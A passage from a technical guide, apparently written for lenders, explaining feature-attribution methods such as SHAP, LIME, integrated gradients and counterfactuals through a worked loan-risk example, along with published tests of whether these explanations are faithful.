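SHAP avoids the double counting by using Shapley values from game theory. The analyst first picks a reference input to compare the applicant with, here an applicant with none of the three problems and a risk of 10. The analyst then changes the reference's features to the applicant's values one at a time, notes how much the score changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

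Debt adds 10 points in the half of the six possible orders where it comes before the late payment. It adds 30 in the other half, because the interaction is then active, so its average is 20. The late payment adds 15 points when it comes before debt and 35 when it comes after, so its average is 25. Short history always adds 5. The three values add up to 50, and debt and the late payment each get half of the interaction's 20 points.

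The general formula for feature i out of M features is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of features that leaves out i. v(A) is the model's output when the features in A have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in A come before i. For debt, the sets are the empty set, late payment, short history, and both together, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding debt to these sets changes the output by 10, 30, 10 and 30, so the weighted sum is again 20.

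Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP by proving that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add these up, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the values add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the starting output. Second, a feature missing from the case gets a value of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of the other features, that feature's value does not fall.

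This is a strong result about dividing a total, but it doesn't prove that the lender needs a division. It is also weak evidence of what people find natural, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee tested separately. They showed 34 online participants the first fever-and-cough tree and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which SHAP also gives. This is evidence that people find SHAP's division plausible, but only for a model with two features.

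#### The reference input

The proof doesn't specify which reference to use, and the choice can substantially change the explanation. Suppose the analyst keeps the same model and applicant but compares her with a customer whose only problem is high debt, rather than with one who has no problems. This customer's risk is 20, which leaves 40 points to explain. Debt gets 0 because both people have it, the late payment gets 35 because its share now includes the full effect of its interaction with debt, and short history gets 5.

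Sometimes the reference depends on an arbitrary choice about how to code the data. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a model that uses height, weight and gender, with a reference in which every feature is zero. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models give identical predictions. An all-zero reference is common because it is easy to program, so a lender should check what zero stands for in each column.

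Chen and colleagues prefer to average over many reference cases. With all eight types of applicant as references, the average starting risk is 30, and the refused applicant's values become 12.5 for debt, 15 for the late payment and 2.5 for short history. These values are smaller because many people in the reference group share her problems. The reference group should fit the question. For example, to explain why she was refused when others got loans, the lender could use only applicants it approved.

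#### LIME and its weights

Ribeiro and colleagues describe how LIME builds its simple local model. The program makes many variants of the case by switching some of its features off, and gets the black box's output for each. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. It then picks a small number of features, fits a weighted linear model with them, and reports the slopes as the explanation. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises:

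Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the original case and z is a variant. The distance between them is d, the penalty Ω keeps g simple, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The loan model has only eight cases, so the fit can use all of them. If they have equal weight, the best linear model is 5 + 20D + 25L + 5S. Its slopes match the Shapley values, but it predicts a risk of 55 for the applicant, whose risk is 60, and it is wrong by 5 points in each of the other cases as well. (The match is a coincidence of this formula. If the interaction had involved all three features, the linear fit would have given each of them 5 points of it and Shapley values 6.7.)

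If each change to the applicant's features cuts a case's weight to a quarter, the slopes become 26, 31 and 5, and the prediction for the applicant improves to 59.2. As the weight concentrates further on the nearest cases, the first two slopes approach 30 and 35, the drops from removing one feature at a time. LIME's explanation therefore depends on σ, a setting its reader probably never sees.

The main assumption is that the black box is nearly linear close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if it is very non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing the result to the user. This is worth doing because a poor fit is a clear warning, although a good fit is reassuring only about the variants the program tried. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017)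 adds that local models have to trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the size of the area they describe, and that these limits are hard to explain to a layperson.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and Shapley values are closely related. Their method, Kernel SHAP, fits the same kind of linear model but weights the variants by:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features that still have the applicant's values, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the fit to match the reference and the applicant exactly. In the loan example, the other six cases all have a weight of 1/3, and the result is 10 + 20D + 25L + 5S. This correctly gives 10 for the reference and 60 for the applicant, but it gives 30 for someone with high debt alone, whose risk is 20, so Shapley values that add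 up correctly for the person they explain can be a poor guide to other people's risk.

Thirty features can form more than a billion sets, so Kernel SHAP evaluates a random sample of them, and its results vary between runs. Chen and colleagues compared several sampling schemes on XGBoost models. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled set with the set of remaining features converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, schemes that spent more samples on the features with the most variable effects did better. A lender can check its setup by explaining the same applicants twice and seeing whether the main reasons change.

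#### Gradient methods for neural networks

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes as one feature changes very slightly. Neural-network software already calculates gradients during training, so they are convenient to use for explanations. They are no use for boosted trees, whose outputs change in steps and are flat in between.

If the loan formula also accepted values between 0 and 1, the applicant's gradients would be 30 for debt, 35 for the late payment and 5 for short history. But a plain gradient can miss an important feature. Suppose a network's risk estimate rises with each of the first two late payments and then levels off. For a customer with four late payments, one more or one fewer makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though late payments are the reason for her high score.

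Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The program moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the case x, measures the gradient at many points along the way, and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. In the loan example, with the problem-free reference, the gradient for debt is 10 + 20α, which rises from 10 to 30 along the line and averages 20. Debt therefore gets 20, the late payment 25 and short history 5. These results match the Shapley values and again add up to 50.

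The two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two features. Both features are 0 in the reference, and they are 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line between the reference and the case. Shapley values give each feature half. They call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

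Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gives four corrected versions. The method still needs a reference input. For images this is usually a black picture, so a black pixel can never receive any credit, even if the network relies on it. The straight line from the reference to the actual input may also pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the gradients mean little.

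#### Why the answers differ

| Calculation for the refused applicant | Debt | Late payment | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 30 | 35 | 5 | 70 |
| Shapley values, reference with no problems | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| Shapley values, reference with high debt | 0 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Shapley values, all eight types as references | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Linear fit, all cases weighted equally | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
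| Linear fit, weight cut to a quarter per change | 26 | 31 | 5 | 62 |

All of these numbers are correct, and all describe the same model. They differ because the methods measure different things: the effect of changing one feature, each feature's share of the difference from another applicant's score, or the straight line that best fits the scores of similar people. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, conclude that such disagreements reveal something about the model only if the methods share settings, including the reference and the way of removing features. They recommend reporting these settings with every explanation. Some disagreements come from errors, such as too few random samples or a mistake in the code, and a lender can recognise those only if it knows what each method was meant to measure.

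Confusing the questions can lead to a wrong decision. If the applicant paid off her debt, her risk would fall from 60 to 30 and the lender would approve her. But a loan officer who sees a Shapley value of 20 for debt may subtract it from 60 and tell her that her risk would be 40 and she would still be refused. The same mistake with the late payment gives a risk of 60 − 25 = 35, when the true figure is 25.

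Lundberg, Erion and Lee describe a more detailed form of SHAP that can help here, called SHAP interaction values, which report the joint effects of pairs of features separately. For the applicant and the problem-free reference, the values are 10 for debt, 15 for the late payment, 5 for short history and 20 for debt and late payment together. These are the terms of the formula, so the officer can see that removing debt removes the 20 as well as the 10. The explanation is much longer, however, because 30 features have 435 pairs.

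### Correlated features

SHAP needs one more decision when features are related, as they are in almost any loan file. To calculate the model's output with only some of the applicant's features, the program has to fill in the others. It can draw them from the reference cases without regard to the features it already has. This is the marginal or interventional version:

v(A) = average of f(applicant's values for A, values for the rest from the reference cases)

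Or it can draw them only from people who resemble the applicant on the features in A, which is the conditional version:

v(A) = average of f over people who share the applicant's values for A

Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant's credit cards are close to their limit. In its data, this is true of everyone with high debt and of nobody else. The loan formula ignores it. With all eight types of applicant equally common, the two versions give:

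| | Debt | Cards near limit | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 12.5 | 0 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 5.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 2.5 |

The marginal version gives the unused feature no credit. The conditional version gives it as much credit as debt, because anyone who knows that the applicant's cards are near their limit can infer that she has high debt and expect a higher score. This also happens with real data. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that doesn't use body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index high importance because it is related to arm circumference and blood pressure.

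The marginal version is usually better for a developer looking for faults, since it shows which columns the calculation uses. However, it may run the model on impossible cases, such as a person with high debt and unused cards. This does no harm if the model is a formula, but a trained black box can give almost any output for a case unlike its training data. The conditional version avoids such cases and may suit an auditor checking whether a model indirectly reflects a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, through other features. It would be a bad basis for a letter to an applicant, because the letter could cite a feature the model did not use.

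Sarpong and Commey cite one group of researchers that recommends the marginal version of SHAP for almost every use, and another that prefers the conditional version for risk management. Lundberg and Lee originally mixed the two, defining SHAP with conditional averages and then approximating them by treating the features as independent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the same prediction can have many different Shapley values despite the uniqueness proof, depending on how the method switches features off.

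Practice is just as divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the most common SHAP program for boosted trees, use the marginal version by default. Readers of a report therefore need to know which version was used, and "we used SHAP" does not specify it.

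The conditional version is also harder to compute, because the lender has to estimate how its features depend on each other. Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in the data will exactly match a height of 5.879 feet, for example. Analysts can accept approximate matches, assume a bell-shaped distribution or train another model to fill in the missing values, but each option can introduce errors that are hard to measure. The 2026 paper on tabular foundation models uses those networks for this estimation. Software such as the shapr package offers several methods but, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, doesn't attach reliable margins of error to the importance values.

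### How TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees

For most models, exact Shapley values require an output for every possible set of features. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced, avoids this for decision trees and models that add the outputs of several trees.

It relies on two facts. The first is that the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the program can explain each tree separately. The loan formula, for instance, is the sum of a starting value and four tiny trees, which contribute 10D, 15L, 5S and 20DL. With the problem-free reference, the last tree gives 10 points each to debt and the late payment. Adding the 10 from the first tree and the 15 from the second gives the familiar totals of 20 for debt and 25 for the late payment.

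TreeSHAP also uses the fact that a case's route to an end point of a tree depends only on the features along that path. In a model with 100 features, a path with six splits involves at most six of them, and the rest can't affect whether the case arrives there. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and tracks the share of all feature sets that would lead to each branch. It counts sets of different sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently. The work per end point then grows with the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with every additional feature. For trees of depth six and 30 features, the factor is 36 instead of about a billion.

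Averaging over all orders is still essential. An older shortcut follows the case down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average prediction. For a patient with both symptoms in the first fever-and-cough tree, the average goes from 20 to 40 after the split on fever and to 80 after the split on cough. The shortcut therefore gives fever 20 and cough 40, although both symptoms affect the tree's predictions identically and fever gets less only because it is at the top.

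TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version compares the applicant with a set of reference cases and gives exact marginal values. The path-dependent version needs no reference cases. At a split on a feature it treats as unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a biased estimate of the conditional values, because the branches only roughly capture the relationships between features.

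The lender also has to check the attributions' units. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually add up log-odds, so an attribution of 0.9 may be in log-odds, in which case it cannot be reported as percentage points. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a version of the algorithm that can explain transformed outputs, such as the model's error on each case.

### What would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation names changes to the input that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defines it as a statement that a score arose because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values for those variables, and everything else the same, the score would have been different. Ideally the changes are as small as possible. For a refused applicant x, the program searches for an alternative x′ that minimises:

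d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 35

The applicant in the loan example has two single-change counterfactuals. Her risk would be 30 without the high debt and 25 without the late payment, so either change would reverse the refusal. Without the short history her risk would be 55, and she would still be refused. Her Shapley values rank the late payment above the debt, but removing either would get her the loan, and the debt may be the only one she can change now.

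This is why the choice of distance d matters. The distance can count the changed features, add up the sizes of the changes, or penalize some changes more than others and rule out impossible ones, such as becoming younger. The 2017 paper suggests giving people several different counterfactuals, since a single one may require a change they cannot make. It also warns that the nearest input with a different result may not be a possible case. In image recognition, for example, changes too small to see can change a network's answer.

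A counterfactual is true by construction if the program has checked it against the model, but people may draw false conclusions from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice still holds now that she is 34 and perhaps earns more. In a complex model, either assumption can be false.

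Their solution is to publish the limits together with the advice. In one of their examples, which uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to open a savings account with at least 100 marks. Any larger amount works too, but only as long as she doesn't also open a checking account, a condition few people would have guessed. Working out such limits is fairly easy for a single tree but harder for hundreds.

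A counterfactual also doesn't list everything the model uses. The applicant's short history adds 5 points to her risk, but neither of her one-change counterfactuals includes it. The 2017 paper makes the same point about discrimination: a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race had no effect.

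### What simple rule approximates the model

To build a surrogate model, an analyst collects a large number of inputs, records the black box's output for each, and trains a small tree or rule list to predict those outputs. She then measures how often the two agree on new cases:

agreement = cases with the same output from both models / all test cases

For the loan model, the rule "refuse if the applicant has high debt and a recent late payment" agrees with all eight decisions. It is shorter than the formula and easier to discuss with a manager, but it reproduces only the decisions, not the estimated risk, which ranges from 10 to 30 among approved applicants. A lender that uses risk to set interest rates would also need a surrogate for the scores.

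A rule can agree with the black box on most applicants without explaining its decisions. If a lender's black box refuses 5% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals. The analyst should check agreement separately for refused and approved applicants. She also has to assume that a short, accurate rule exists and that future applicants will resemble the ones whose data she used.

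If no short rule fits the whole model, one may still fit a single decision. A method called Anchors looks for conditions that almost guarantee the same result whatever the other features are. In Sarpong and Commey's notation, a rule A is good enough if:

P( f(z) = f(x) when A holds for z ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here z is a randomly altered version of the case x, and δ is the share of exceptions the user will accept. For the refused applicant, high debt and a late payment together guarantee a refusal. For an approved applicant with none of the three problems, "no recent late payment" is enough by itself for approval, since no one without a late payment has a risk above 25. Staff can use rules like these, unlike a list of attributions, to tell when an explanation also applies to other customers.

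Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a surrogate uses the same features as the black box. In the data where credit cards near their limit and high debt always go together, a surrogate could learn "refuse if the cards are near their limit and there is a recent late payment." It would match every decision while using a feature that the loan model never uses.

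## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A lender usually cannot compare an explanation with the truth, but it can check for properties that any faithful explanation must have. For example, the explanation must change if the model changes completely. These tests can expose particular faults, but an explanation that passes all of them may still be wrong. The lender should run the cheapest tests first so that it can drop any tool that fails before paying for the others.

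### Repeat the run

The analyst runs the explanation tool twice on the same applicants with the same settings. TreeSHAP should give identical numbers because it does not sample. Kernel SHAP and LIME do sample, so small differences are normal, but if the main reasons change, the tool needs more samples. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) raised the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed, which took 3,000 samples per case for LIME on two tabular datasets.

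A stricter version adds a little random noise to the case. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, did this with records on malnutrition in Madagascar, using ten noisy copies of each of 30 test cases. A score of 1 means the explanation did not change. With a random forest, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. With a neural network, which required Kernel SHAP, the scores were 0.694 and 0.738. The dataset had only 253 records, so these figures don't show how stable the tools would be on loan data. Instability under noise can also come from the model. If the model's output jumps when an applicant's income changes by a few pounds, a faithful explanation should jump too.

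Stability is a weak requirement, because a tool that gave "income" as every explanation would be perfectly stable. A similar problem occurred in Ralinirina and colleagues' results, where the highest score, 0.978 for SHAP on XGBoost, included cases in which TreeSHAP had given every feature a value of zero.

### Scramble the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a neural network. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each layer, they explained the same picture again and measured how similar the new map was to the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look very different.

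In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could not have learned any real connection between pictures and labels. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights whole regions of a picture, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when the network's weights were random. The maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without a model or training data.

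With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. But the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original ones fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survived because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference picture, so pixels that differ a lot stand out whatever the network has learned. Similarly, an extremely high income on a loan application is far from most reference inputs, so it may get a large attribution from almost any model. The analyst should therefore compare the numbers, including their signs, instead of judging charts by eye.

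Boosted trees have no weights to scramble, so the lender can instead randomly reassign the recorded defaults among past applicants and retrain the model. It then runs the explanation tool again on the same refused applicants. If the tool gives much the same reasons as before, those reasons do not come from anything the model learned about default.

An explanation that passes the test depends on the model but may still be inaccurate. Failing is not quite conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and its maps highlighted the right object. A lender should therefore run the test on its own data rather than rely on a published list of good and bad methods.

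### Remove the top-ranked features

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should change the output more than removing the bottom ones. In the loan example, the applicant's risk is 60% and her Shapley values rank the late payment first, debt second and short history third. The analyst removes a feature by setting it to 0, its value in the problem-free reference.

| Order of removal | Risk after each removal (%) | Average fall from 60 |
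|---|---|---|
| Late payment, debt, short history | 25, 15, 10 | 43.3 |
| Debt, late payment, short history | 30, 15, 10 | 41.7 |
| Short history, debt, late payment | 55, 25, 10 | 30.0 |
| Average over all six orders | | 37.8 |

The ranking passes because it does better than a random order. The test easily detects a ranking that puts short history first, but barely distinguishes between the top two rows.

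For text models, analysts often test an explanation by keeping only the top-ranked words to see whether the model still makes the same prediction (sufficiency), and by deleting those words to see whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness). In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured both for a language model that predicts which human-rights violations a court case alleges. They then retrained the model with an extra penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The model classified cases as well as before, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A meaningless penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. A lender that retrains its model should therefore test the explanations again, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

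Like permutation importance, removal can create cases unlike any in the training data. If two features carry the same information and the model uses both, removing one may have almost no effect. The result also depends on the value that replaces the removed feature. If the applicant is compared with a customer who also has high debt, her debt correctly gets a Shapley value of 0, yet removing the debt cuts her risk by 30 points. The explanation would fail the test only because the two use different comparisons.

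Some researchers instead retrain the model without the top features. This avoids the unfamiliar cases, but it measures how well a new model performs without those features, not how much the existing model uses them. Krishna and colleagues also point out that the people who need an explanation often have no access to the underlying model, as when a lender buys its model from a vendor.

### Use a model whose workings are known

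A more direct test is to run the tool on a model people can already read. The lender may have one, because it should have built a good glass-box model when it measured the accuracy gap.

In their heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues treated their EBM as if it were a black box, ran Kernel SHAP and LIME on it, and compared the resulting feature rankings with the EBM's own exact importances. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

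Kernel SHAP reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. If there are no ties, 0.870 means that it ordered 93.5% of the pairs correctly. LIME stayed at about 0.626, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it had. Its list of the ten most important features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the true list. This index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of ten with six features in common have an index of 6/14, or 0.43. LIME therefore missed about four of the top ten, slightly fewer than the roughly half that Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe.

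The study also reports a score of 0.884 for TreeSHAP, but this isn't comparable with the other scores, even though it is the highest. TreeSHAP was explaining an XGBoost model, while its importances were compared with those of the EBM. XGBoost may rely on somewhat different features, so even a perfect explanation of it could score 0.884. The comparison can't separate any error in TreeSHAP from real differences between the models.

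LIME reports the slopes of a local linear model, which are not the same quantity as the EBM's importances, and this difference may explain part of its shortfall. The results for both LIME and Kernel SHAP also cover only global importance. Errors in individual explanations can cancel out in an average, but a refused applicant needs a correct explanation of her own score. The lender can check individual explanations by comparing the tool's output with the EBM's exact contributions for each of a few hundred applicants. A tool that does badly on this test is unlikely to do better on a black box with more complicated interactions, though a good result does not guarantee accuracy there.

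### Compare several methods

Many practitioners already compare methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. Instead, they checked whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

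Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. For the refused applicant, the top two features by Shapley value are late payment and debt with the problem-free reference, and late payment and short history with the high-debt reference. Feature agreement for k = 2 is therefore 1/2, and so is rank agreement, since late payment comes first both times.

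They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that one method tended to rank features low when the other ranked them high. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which have 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images when both treated patches of the picture as features.

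When methods disagree, people have few good ways to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a simple gradient method in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, 12 described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution at all (reported as 86%, though the sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much), and two said they would measure which explanation was more faithful.

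Correct methods can disagree because they measure different things, so the analyst should first give them the same reference and the same way of removing features. If they still disagree, she can test the disputed features on the model. For example, if a past bankruptcy raised an applicant's risk according to one method and lowered it according to another, she can remove the bankruptcy and see how the score changes.

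Agreement is weak evidence too, because related methods can share the same fault. In the experiments, integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but both use this multiplication, which kept the bird visible in scrambled networks. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make the explanations less confusing, but agreement is then no longer independent evidence that they are right. People can also deliberately make explanation tools give misleading results, so a buyer with reason to distrust a model's supplier should not rely on these tests alone.

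### Compare similar models

The lender can also vary the model and keep the method fixed. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using models that predict about equally well. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of Californian house values and 27 of red wine quality. They shifted one feature at a time and checked whether the predictions moved as the SHAP and LIME explanations suggested. The table shows how often each expected pattern failed to appear.

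| Expected pattern | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
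| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were much better than random at finding the most influential feature, but the size of an attribution was a poor guide to the size of the feature's effect. About three in ten of the features that the tools rated unimportant did affect the prediction or its explanation. A lender should therefore be careful with statements such as "debt mattered twice as much as income" or "postcode played no part".

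The third row is the most relevant to choosing between models. With SHAP, two models had different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. When they did, their behaviour usually did not differ in the way the explanations suggested, and the results were close to those for random attributions. If explanations of two equally accurate models give different main reasons for refusing an applicant, this is weak evidence that the models treat her differently. LIME gave different top features even less often. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether the same feature really dominated every model or LIME hides differences between them.

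They also stress that a missing pattern is not necessarily an error in the tool. SHAP averages over large changes to several features, while their test makes one small change. Many lenders would not consider a model with 15% more squared error equally accurate, so some of the models may have differed more than "similar" suggests.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some failures would remain even if a tool calculated everything perfectly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the most popular type of attribution cannot reliably answer simple questions about what happens when a feature changes. The proof covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the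 average reference output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the same attribution as it would in a model of its own.

An example with one feature contains the main idea. Suppose two models estimate the risk of default from an applicant's credit-card balance:

| Balance | £0 | £3,000 | £4,000 | £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A (%) | 20 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
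| Risk in model B (%) | 20 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

The applicant owes £4,000, and the reference is a balance of zero. Any complete method must attribute 16 − 20 = −4 to her balance in both models, since no other feature can account for the difference. But if she borrows another £1,000, her risk rises in model A and falls in model B. A loan officer who sees only the −4 cannot tell which will happen.

Suppose the officer responds to a −4 by concluding, with probability p, that more borrowing would lower the risk. She is then right about model B with probability p and right about model A with probability 1 − p. These always add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the explanation and tossed a coin. The general theorem has the same form:

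specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each of the two kinds of behaviour, in the worst case over all the models that might be in use. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, a flexible enough class of models contains one with both that behaviour and that attribution. The model's output only has to change in the right way somewhere between the applicant and the reference. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

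Two models can also give the same risk for an applicant and everyone like her but have attributions with opposite signs. If a third model matched model A from £3,000 upwards but gave a risk of 10% at a balance of zero, the applicant's attribution would be +6, whereas model A's is negative.

A worst-case theorem does not show that attributions are usually misleading, and for linear models they are correct. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. On simple tables, plain gradients and LIME could do better, because they describe the model's behavior near the case being explained without comparing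 it to a distant reference. On images, no method did much better than chance.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out how another £1,000 of debt would change the result, the lender can add it to the applicant's balance and run the model again. This takes one query and gives an exact answer for that change. The approach takes many queries only when the question covers many features or possible changes.

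*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, single-feature attributions can fail even for a very simple model. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where single ones fail. The loan model gives some idea of why. Its removal effects add up to too much because debt and the late payment interact. If the analyst treats these two features as one group, Shapley values and removal effects both give the group 45 points and short history 5. The explanation is less detailed, however, because it doesn't divide the 45 points between debt and the late payment.

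### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest value

Another objection is that exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. It is equivalent to a lender's system that sends an applicant a reminder if she has not opted out and exactly one of three documents is missing. (If more are missing, a member of staff phones her.) One applicant has not opted out and has sent all three documents, so she gets no reminder.

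Her opt-out setting does not affect this result, because with no documents missing she would get no reminder either way. Marques-Silva and Huang call such a feature irrelevant because it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Here, the only such set is the three documents. But if all 16 combinations of feature values are equally likely, the opt-out setting has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each document.

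The SHAP calculation is correct. A reminder goes out in 3 of the 16 combinations, all among the 8 in which the applicant has not opted out, so learning her setting doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. Her setting therefore made a reminder more likely on average. The mistake is to read the largest SHAP value as the main reason she got no reminder.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the opt-out setting in the example plays no part in producing the result or in changing it. They therefore reject the reply that anyone looking for reasons against a reminder would ignore the setting because its value is positive. They also found that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign in 11.7% of the 65,534 possible rules with four yes-or-no features, a count that excludes the two rules that always give the same answer.

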